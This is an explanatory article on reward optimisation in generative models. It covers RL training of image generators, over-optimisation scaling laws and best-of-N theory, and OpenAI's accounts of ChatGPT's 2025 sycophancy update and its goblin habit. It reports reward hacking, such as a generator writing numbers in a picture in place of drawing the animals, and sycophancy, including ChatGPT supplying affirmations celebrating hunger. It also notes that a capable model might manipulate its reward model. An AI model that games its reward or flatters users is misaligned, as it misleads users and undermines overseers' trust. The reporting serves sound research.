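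Xu and colleagues then used several scorers to select the top three pictures from sets of 9, 25 or 64. People preferred ImageReward's selections to random ones 77.1% of the time, and CLIP's to random ones 69.3% of the time.

ImageReward was better still at comparing whole generators. It ranked six of them in the same order as people did, probably because many of its errors on individual pictures cancelled out in the averages. Six generators are too few to show that its rankings would always match people's.

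### Denoising as a series of decisions

Xu and colleagues also used ImageReward to train a generator. Reinforcement learning usually needs the probability of each output. A language model gets it by multiplying token probabilities, but a diffusion model can reach the same picture by many paths, and adding up all their probabilities is impractical.

Their method avoids the problem by directly calculating how changing the generator's parameters would affect the score. It scores the predicted final picture at a randomly chosen late step, because earlier scores were poor indicators of quality. On real users' prompts, people preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original's 58.8% of the time.

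Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to use ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method, *denoising diffusion policy optimization* (DDPO), treats each denoising step as a decision:

1. The network looks at the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and predicts an average next picture, μ.
2. The software draws the actual next picture at random from a bell curve around μ with standard deviation σ.
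3. After the last step, the reward function scores the finished picture.
4. Training makes the steps that led to a high score more probable, and those that led to a low score less probable.

The probability of a single step is easy to calculate. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

log p = −|next picture − μ|² / (2σ²)

where the numerator is the squared distance between the two pictures. Moving μ towards the picture that the software drew makes that step more probable.

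In one experiment, the prompts were for pictures of 45 kinds of animal riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. A vision-language model described each generated picture in text. The reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt, so nobody had to label the pictures.

Before training, the generator never succeeded with some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". It improved on these after training, which Black and colleagues attribute to what it learned from the other prompts. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although the reward wasn't designed to encourage this.

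### Giving a flow model different attempts to compare

DDPO doesn't work directly with a standard flow model, because each step is deterministic, so the starting noise determines the whole picture. Without randomness in the steps, there is no bell curve around μ, and so no simple step probability for training to raise.

Liu and colleagues solve this by adding noise at every step. Extra noise alone would spoil the pictures, so they also remove slightly more of the old noise. For a step of size h, the update becomes

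next x = x − h·v − h·(σ²/2t)·n + σ·√h·ε

The first two terms on the right are the ordinary step. The third removes some of the network's estimate of the original noise, which is n = x + (1 − t)·v, as substituting the formulas for x and v shows. The last adds fresh random noise ε, with σ controlling the amount. With very small steps, the removal and the addition balance, so the distribution of pictures at each stage is the same as with the ordinary step. Each path is now random, and every step has a probability that training can change.

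Flow-GRPO generates 24 pictures per prompt and uses GRPO to compare their rewards. During training it takes 10 steps per picture instead of 40, which makes training over four times as fast. The pictures are blurrier, but their relative scores are still informative.

The reward gives partial credit for a nearly correct count:

reward = 1 − |objects drawn − objects requested| / objects requested

If the prompt asks for four giraffes, a picture with three gets a reward of 0.75 and one with two gets 0.5. GRPO can therefore learn from a group in which every picture is wrong, as long as some are closer to the right count than others. It couldn't do this with a pass-or-fail reward, because every picture in the group would get the same score.

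### What the GenEval scores mean as hit rates

After training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved in every category:

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 98% | 100% |
| Two objects | 78% | 99% |
| Counting | 50% | 95% |
| Colour of one object | 81% | 92% |
| Position | 24% | 99% |
| Colours of two objects | 52% | 86% |
| Average | 63% | 95% |

Before training, a user would have needed about four attempts on average to get an image that passes, and 11 for a 95% chance of one, if all position prompts were equally hard. After training, the first attempt almost always passes. By the same rough calculation used earlier, the hit rate for the prompt about cubes rises from 6% to 81%.

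The 95% may overstate the improvement, because the same detector provided the training reward and scored the test images. Liu and colleagues kept the test prompts out of training, but this doesn't help if the generator has learned to draw pictures that the detector scores incorrectly.

Other tests suggest that much of the gain is real. On 20 kinds of object left out of the reward training, the score rose from 64% to 90%. After reward training on prompts for two to four objects, the generator drew five or six objects correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different prompts, the position score rose from 0.28 to 0.54 and the counting score from 0.59 to 0.68, but the texture score fell slightly.

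Liu and colleagues also trained the generator to write text on signs, raising accuracy from 59% to 92%. This accuracy score is based on how many characters need correcting, so it isn't a hit rate. A 12-letter sign with one wrong letter scores 92%, but most users would reject it.

Repeated attempts can produce a similar GenEval score without training. *RAISE* (2026) describes a system that generates pictures, checks them against the prompt's requirements and revises its attempts. The system scored 0.94 with an average of 7.3 calls to a vision-language model.

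### How quality and variety suffered

Liu and colleagues trained the generator with and without a KL penalty and assessed its pictures with several automatic measures, including DeQA, which detects distortion and damaged textures, and ImageReward, which predicts people's preferences.

| Version | GenEval | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
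| Trained with the penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |

Without the penalty, the generator drew the right objects, but the pictures looked much worse. Adding the penalty preserved almost all of the quality with an equally high GenEval score, though training took longer. Stopping the unpenalised run early would also have preserved quality, but at a lower GenEval score.

When the reward was PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between pictures, the damage from training without a penalty was instead a loss of variety. The pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical results. Liu and colleagues show this with sample pictures but don't measure it. The quality measures stayed high, perhaps because they reward many of the same features as PickScore. With the penalty, the generator kept its variety and its PickScore was almost as high (23.31, against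 23.41 without it).

Training a generator on the pictures a reward model scores highest can also make it worse. Xu and colleagues tested a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that used ImageReward to score the pictures. People preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original's about half the time after one round of training, but only 21% of the time after three.

Black and colleagues found a stranger failure when they asked for a given number of animals and used a vision-language model as the judge. The generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One result showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". Black and colleagues dealt with such problems by choosing, by eye, the last version of the generator before its pictures deteriorated. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that stopping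 early avoids the collapse but leaves its cause in place.

### Distorted objects that reward models miss

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of different rewards on the same generator in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained versions of Janus-Pro-1B, a small model that builds pictures from tokens, for about 3,000 steps each. One reward, HPS, predicts people's preferences. Another uses an object detector called Grounding DINO, and a third uses a language model to check whether the picture matches the prompt. They also combined HPS with the detector reward.

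Training on HPS led to bright, oversaturated pictures that matched the prompt less well. Training on the detector or the language model led to simple scenes with the objects in the centre. All four versions produced distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the detector helped only partly.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound picture and one containing a visible distortion. They counted how often each reward model gave the sound picture a higher score:

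| Reward model | Sound picture higher | Tie | Distorted picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

Grounding DINO usually gave both pictures in a pair the same score, so training on it does little to discourage distortions. Aesthetic Score is worse. It gave the distorted picture the higher score in 58% of pairs, so training on it could encourage distortions.

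Hong and colleagues added a reward of their own, ArtifactReward. They ask an existing vision-language model whether a picture contains anything unrealistic, using a prompt they refined on about 200 example pictures. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

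The untrained generator scored only 0.36 for realism, so training on HPS alone had made the pictures more realistic by this measure, despite the distortions. The other three versions also scored higher for realism than the untrained generator. Although the rewards were flawed, training on them improved this small generator's results on WISE overall.

Other researchers are replacing the single score with separate checks. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) uses a weighted list of written criteria, since a generator can raise a single score by adjusting brightness, contrast or saturation while ignoring the prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds penalties for known exploits. Some faults, such as unrequested garbled text, are visible in a single picture. The method detects gradual drift by comparing the new picture with one the original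 generator made from the same prompt.

### When people want different pictures

If someone asks for three cubes, a picture with four is wrong no matter who judges it. Questions of taste often have no answer that is right for everyone, and a single score hides the disagreement. If 60% of people prefer vivid colours and 40% prefer muted ones, a Bradley–Terry reward model will score vivid pictures higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

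Suppose the generator starts out making equal numbers of each and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1. If training reaches the optimum, it multiplies the odds of a vivid picture by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58. The generator then makes vivid pictures 98% of the time, even though tastes split only 60–40.

If each user accepts only the kind of picture they prefer, training raises the average hit rate from 50% to 60%. But with four attempts, the original generator would satisfy 94% of users, while the trained one would satisfy only about 63% because it almost never makes a muted picture. This may partly explain why training on PickScore without a penalty produced a single style. Asking for muted colours in the prompt would help if the reward also measures whether the picture follows the prompt and the generator can still make muted pictures.

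## How far a reward can be pushed before quality falls

Several of the generators described so far got worse when training went on too long, even though their reward kept rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Finding the point where quality peaks takes a lot of work, because people have to judge many versions of a generator that differ only slightly.

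### A large reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the measurement affordable by replacing human raters with a reward model. The experiment treated scores from this *gold* model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT study, as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. Gao and colleagues set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller *proxy* reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

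They then optimised a generator with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

Two simple curves fit the gold scores well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator. Then

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

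The starting generator has a score of 0. The score rises faster at first when α is larger, and starts to fall sooner when β is larger. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

Gao and colleagues found these curves by trying different shapes. They chose the best-of-N curve using results with up to 1,000 attempts, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

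For example, with invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-N peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. By the usual formula for best-of-N, reaching that divergence takes about 1,400 attempts.

| Attempts | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |

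The curve is flat near its peak. A hundred attempts give 94% of the best possible gain, so a developer who stops early loses little. The score would return to 0 only at d = 5, after about 200 billion attempts. Best-of-N is therefore fairly safe in this example, because nobody can run enough attempts to seriously lower the score.

Reinforcement learning can move the generator much further, because each update starts from the generator that the previous one produced. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. But PPO needed more KL than best-of-N both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

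### Why the highest scores mislead

One cause is random error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow bell curves with an average of 0. Among outputs with a given proxy score, the average true quality is

proxy score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variance, outputs with a proxy score of 3 have an average true quality of only 1.5. The other 1.5 comes from error, since an output is more likely to get a very high score if the error is in its favour.

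Noise of this kind makes the gain smaller than the proxy predicts, but it can't make quality fall. If the true gain is half the predicted gain, it still grows as the predicted gain does. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimisation producing outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy that has learned to favour longer answers, as the reward model for summaries had, will keep rewarding extra length that adds nothing, even when the answers are already longer than any in its training data.

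One of their examples shows that the gold model's score for a single prompt can fall and then recover as the number of attempts grows. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had only 12 million parameters. With 10 attempts, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With 30,000, it was an explanation of potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The gold model makes mistakes too, since it scored this answer slightly above the correct one, a sponge.

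The main limitation of the design is that it measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. If labellers reward flattery, for example, a model that copies their preferences perfectly will reward it too. Gao and colleagues also warn that a more capable generator might manipulate its reward model, in which case their curves could no longer hold.

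*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment (2026)* gives another way to see when quality will fall. It expresses the gain from ideal KL-penalised training as a covariance over the original generator's outputs. Training multiplies the probability of each output by a weight proportional to e^(score/β), where β is now the weight of the KL penalty. The change in average true quality is the covariance between quality and this weight:

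change in quality = average of (quality × weight) − average quality

where the weights average 1. With a large β, the weights are nearly equal, and the change depends on whether high scores go with high quality across ordinary outputs. With a small β, a handful of top-scoring outputs have almost all the weight. If those few are bad, quality falls below its starting point, even if the proxy ranks most outputs correctly.

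### What larger reward models and more data buy

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies led to higher gold scores and a later peak. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of proxy, and the benefit came from a smaller β. The peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

so a small change in β can move it a long way. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20. Reducing β to 0.3 moves the peak to about 106 and raises the best gold score from 1.8 to 3.1. (These coefficients are also invented.)

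With best-of-N, a better proxy raises the score less at a realistic number of attempts than it does at the peak. Reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 in the earlier example raises the peak score from 1.25 to 1.67, but reaching the new peak takes about 180,000 attempts. With 100 attempts, the same change raises the score only from 1.18 to 1.36.

Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, so the larger generator didn't over-optimise sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger one started from a higher score and gained less.

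More comparisons helped only above a minimum of about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, but training on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for how the curves change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested each on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 attempts per prompt. If M is the number of comparisons, the peak gold score fits

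peak = a + b√(log M)

where a and b are constants. This function grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores and a straight line in log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment can't distinguish the two. For the two larger proxies, the formula fitted significantly better than the line. The data clearly rule out a peak that grows in proportion to M or to the square root of M. The slow growth also appeared when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-N with an approximation of ideal KL-penalised training, and when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

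Their theory suggests how far to optimise. If the rewards of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then no method that uses M comparisons and a KL divergence of K can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify at most about 2.3 more units of KL.

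The independence assumption is strong because it means that judging one response gives no information about the quality of another. But real reward models are useful because they generalise. Aouad and colleagues allow for generalisation only roughly, by letting the same response suit several prompts. The experiments support the slow growth with data, but nobody has tested it with human labels or with a generator trained by reinforcement learning.

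The square root of K also depends on the bell curve. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that the exact gain in the reward being optimised, under ideal KL-penalised training, is

β × (KL from old to new + KL from new to old)

For bell-curve rewards, this equals σ√(2K), so the two results agree. For other rewards, the gain can be smaller. For example, a reward that is either 0 or 1 can't rise further once every output earns a 1.

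### Ensembles, KL penalties and fresh labels

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same output. Averaging their scores reduces errors that differ between the models. If any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging m of them multiplies the variance of the error by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

With a correlation of 0.5 between models, averaging five of them reduces the variance to 60% of its original value, and averaging more can't reduce it below 50%.

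According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking (2026)*, combining scores from several reward models conservatively, for example by using the lowest, can substantially reduce over-optimisation, especially when the labels are noisy. Ensembles work better if developers repeat each model's whole training from a different random start, rather than only the final stage on comparisons, but this is far more expensive. Experiments have also found that all the models can still reward the same bad habit, and then neither the average nor the lowest score reveals it.

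Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the generator had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, with or without the widely used KL penalty. At the same divergence, the penalty raised only the proxy score. The penalty only kept the generator from moving further, so ending the training early would have worked as well.

A penalty worked better in the image experiments with Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it preserved picture quality at an equally high GenEval score. Stopping early would have lowered that score. This may be because the GenEval reward did not measure picture quality, so the penalty could protect it without interfering with the counting of objects. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the proxy was meant to measure the same quality as the gold model. They also say that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

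Any limit on KL also has a drawback. *PIRA (2025)* points out that keeping the generator close to its starting point often leaves part of the possible improvement unused. A small set of trustworthy labels can help set the limit. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP (2026)* describes a method that combines several models to generate answers and weights each model using a few examples with gold scores. For maths problems, those examples can come from an answer key.

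Fresh labels on the new outputs address the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit of splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances d add up, the final gold score increases by

β × d × log k

With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would add about 2.5 to a score of 1.8. They derived this estimate from their curve and did not test it. The formula can't hold for every number of rounds, k, because it implies that the score improves without limit as k grows. The new labels also have to be better than the proxy's own judgements. If the labellers share the proxy's mistake, another round will reinforce it.

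### How errors grow with the number of attempts

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how badly best-of-N can do with an imperfect reward model. Suppose the true reward for a prompt lies between 0 and 1. Their result uses two quantities:

- ε is the typical error of the reward model on the generator's ordinary outputs. More precisely, ε² is the average of (predicted reward − true reward)².
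- C measures how hard it is to find outputs as good as those of some ideal generator. It is the average, over the ideal generator's outputs, of their probability under that generator divided by their probability under the real one. If the ideal generator writes only correct answers, in the real one's proportions, C is 1 divided by the hit rate.

Apart from constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the ideal generator's average reward by at most

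C/N + ε√N

More attempts shrink C/N because the batch is more likely to contain a good output, but they increase ε√N because best-of-N can make an output up to N times as probable. If the reward model's errors are concentrated in outputs that become N times as probable, the average squared error rises from ε² to Nε², so the typical error rises from ε to ε√N. A typical error of 0.02 on ordinary outputs could become 0.2 with 100 attempts and 1, the whole range of the reward, with 2,500.

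The two terms are equal when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is about 460 attempts, and each term is about 0.02, so the shortfall is at most about 0.04. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall much below ε√C, which is about 0.003 here. Even with the best N, the shortfall of best-of-N can therefore be much larger than the best possible guarantee.

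Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, doesn't always return the top-scoring output. It gives each output the weight

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

and sets the cut-off λ so that the weights average 1. The software then goes through the attempts and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. An output twice as far above the cut-off is twice as likely to be accepted. Under an ideal KL-penalised generator, by contrast, the weight grows exponentially, so one badly overrated output can dominate. Here, β controls how strongly the method favours high scores, and more attempts only make it follow the intended weights more closely. Its guarantee therefore doesn't get worse as N grows, but the best β depends on ε and C, which a developer usually doesn't know.

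Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K using Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with up to 8,192 attempts per problem. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single attempt.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 |

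With the weakest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers gave worse results than answering once. Pessimism avoided that loss, but it offered no advantage with the two largest reward models. The comparison favours pessimism because Huang and colleagues chose the best β in each case but kept the number of answers at 8,192. Many of the differences on the other benchmarks were too small to be significant.

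They expected small differences on these tasks because their theory shows that best-of-N is close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, provided N is well chosen. The method should have a larger advantage when quality varies by degree.

### Choosing at random from the top

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) question whether average reward is the right standard. Reward models usually learn only which output is better, and doubling every score changes the squared error ε² without changing which output best-of-N picks. Sriraman and Block therefore judge a method by how often its output beats an ordinary one, and measure the reward model's error e as the share of pairs of ordinary outputs that it ranks wrongly.

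By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, apart from a logarithmic factor. It can still over-optimise, because the part of its possible shortfall that comes from the reward model's errors grows roughly as N × e. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose a small change:

1. Draw N outputs and rank them by score.
2. Keep the top N/M, where M is a number fixed in advance.
3. Return one of these at random.

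With N = 10,000 and M = 100, the system returns a random output from the top 100. Drawing more attempts identifies the top 1% more accurately without favouring the most extreme scores. The reward model's errors can then cause a shortfall of about M × e, however large N becomes.

In the earlier example of a reward model whose wrong answers had more widely spread scores, the accuracy of best-of-N rose to about 75% with ten attempts and then fell towards zero as N grew. Choosing at random from the top 10% instead would be right about 77% of the time, with any large number of attempts. Choosing from the top 0.1% would be right only about 47% of the time. The proof therefore removes the danger of drawing too many attempts, but a developer can still over-optimise by setting M too high.

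The guarantee is also weak for the reward models people use. If a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, e is 0.2, and M × e reaches 1 at M = 5. Since a win rate can't fall short by more than 1, the theorem guarantees nothing beyond that point. The method may work much better than the theorem guarantees, but Sriraman and Block report no experiments.

The two papers reach different conclusions about best-of-N because they count mistakes differently. Sriraman and Block prove that pessimism can do far worse than their method on win rate, and that a small error on pairs doesn't guarantee a good average reward. A slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one count as the same loss in a win rate, which may be acceptable for a writing assistant. Average reward is the better standard for medical advice, where one very bad answer can outweigh many small improvements, if the developer can put a number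 on the harm.

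## ChatGPT's flattery and goblins: rewards that taught the wrong habit

OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which ChatGPT picked up a habit from its rewards. In April 2025, an update caused it to flatter users. From late 2025, its answers mentioned goblins increasingly often. OpenAI hadn't meant to encourage either habit, but each investigation pointed to a reward that favoured the habit.

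### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

The first case involved an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, cites a Bloomberg report that a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them.

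Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, even when they are wrong or need a warning.

OpenAI trains each update of this kind in the same two stages as InstructGPT, but with several reward signals at once. These signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The developers give each signal a weight, and the weights determine which answers score highest overall.

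The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weight given to user feedback can change which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer correcting the user scores 0.3 higher than a flattering answer on the primary signal, but the flattering answer scores 0.5 higher on user feedback. The total reward is the primary score plus w times the feedback score. The correction leads by 0.05 if w is 0.5, and the flattering answer leads by 0.05 if w is 0.7.

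Suppose the generator flatters users in 20% of its answers before training, and the KL penalty has the same weight as in InstructGPT, 0.02. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(0.05/0.02), or about 12. Flattery then falls to 2% of answers if w is 0.5, but rises to 75% if w is 0.7.

The new thumbs signal may not have been the only cause of the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It hasn't published a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would show how much of the flattery the signal caused.

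### Why the tests didn't stop the launch

The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. This was weak evidence that the update was sound, because such tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with users' choices between answers and how much they use ChatGPT. The training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, so it was likely to do well on them. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar problem with programs, where using the same tests to choose a program and to judge it hides the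 faults those tests miss.

The clearest warning came from the experienced staff whom OpenAI asks to talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which wasn't explicitly on their list of things to check. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over their impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

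The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that the model was behaving badly. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation). This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

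OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user who is told that a business plan is brilliant may give the answer a thumbs-up and later lose money on the plan, but the thumbs-up records only the first reaction. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

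### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

If people consistently choose agreeable answers, a reward model trained on their choices could learn to prefer them too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. They used GPT-4 to label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, then fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from the labels.

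Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

Agreeing is often the right response, however, because many users are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore recorded both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They used a language model as the grader, and in a check it matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. They applied this grader to HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators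 from five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer wins, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

(The last column is calculated from the others.)

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate. The preference also depends on who is judging. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, the less agreeable answer led by 2.3 points.

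But a weak preference in the data can still have a large effect after training, as with the vivid and muted pictures. With the same KL penalty, a win rate of 59% would lead ideal training to multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by about 35.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested whether the direction of the preference predicts the result. They used factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

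They then used best-of-N on ordinary responses from a generator. As the number of attempts increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others, where the answers became more truthful.

A reward model can favour correction on average even when people usually prefer agreement. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so a Bradley–Terry reward model that fitted these choices exactly would score corrections slightly higher on average.

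The thumbs signal may have been especially prone to sycophancy because users were rating answers to their own messages. A user who believes something false is likely to mark down an answer that corrects it, while an independent labeller may not share the belief. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who wrote the prompts also rate the answers. The large margin in Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own questions, fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

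Replacing people with a language model as judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions that emphasised values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the resulting scores. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played down the same values. When the values were chosen at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

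They also found a cause unrelated to training. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

### Where the goblins came from

The second incident was less serious but easier to trace, because OpenAI could count how often a particular word appeared. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was too familiar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These were mostly figures of speech, such as calling something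 a "little goblin", and OpenAI didn't consider them alarming.

After GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. It told the model to be playful and avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average response with this personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without it.

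The instruction to be playful could explain some of this without any fault in training. To look for another cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with either word.

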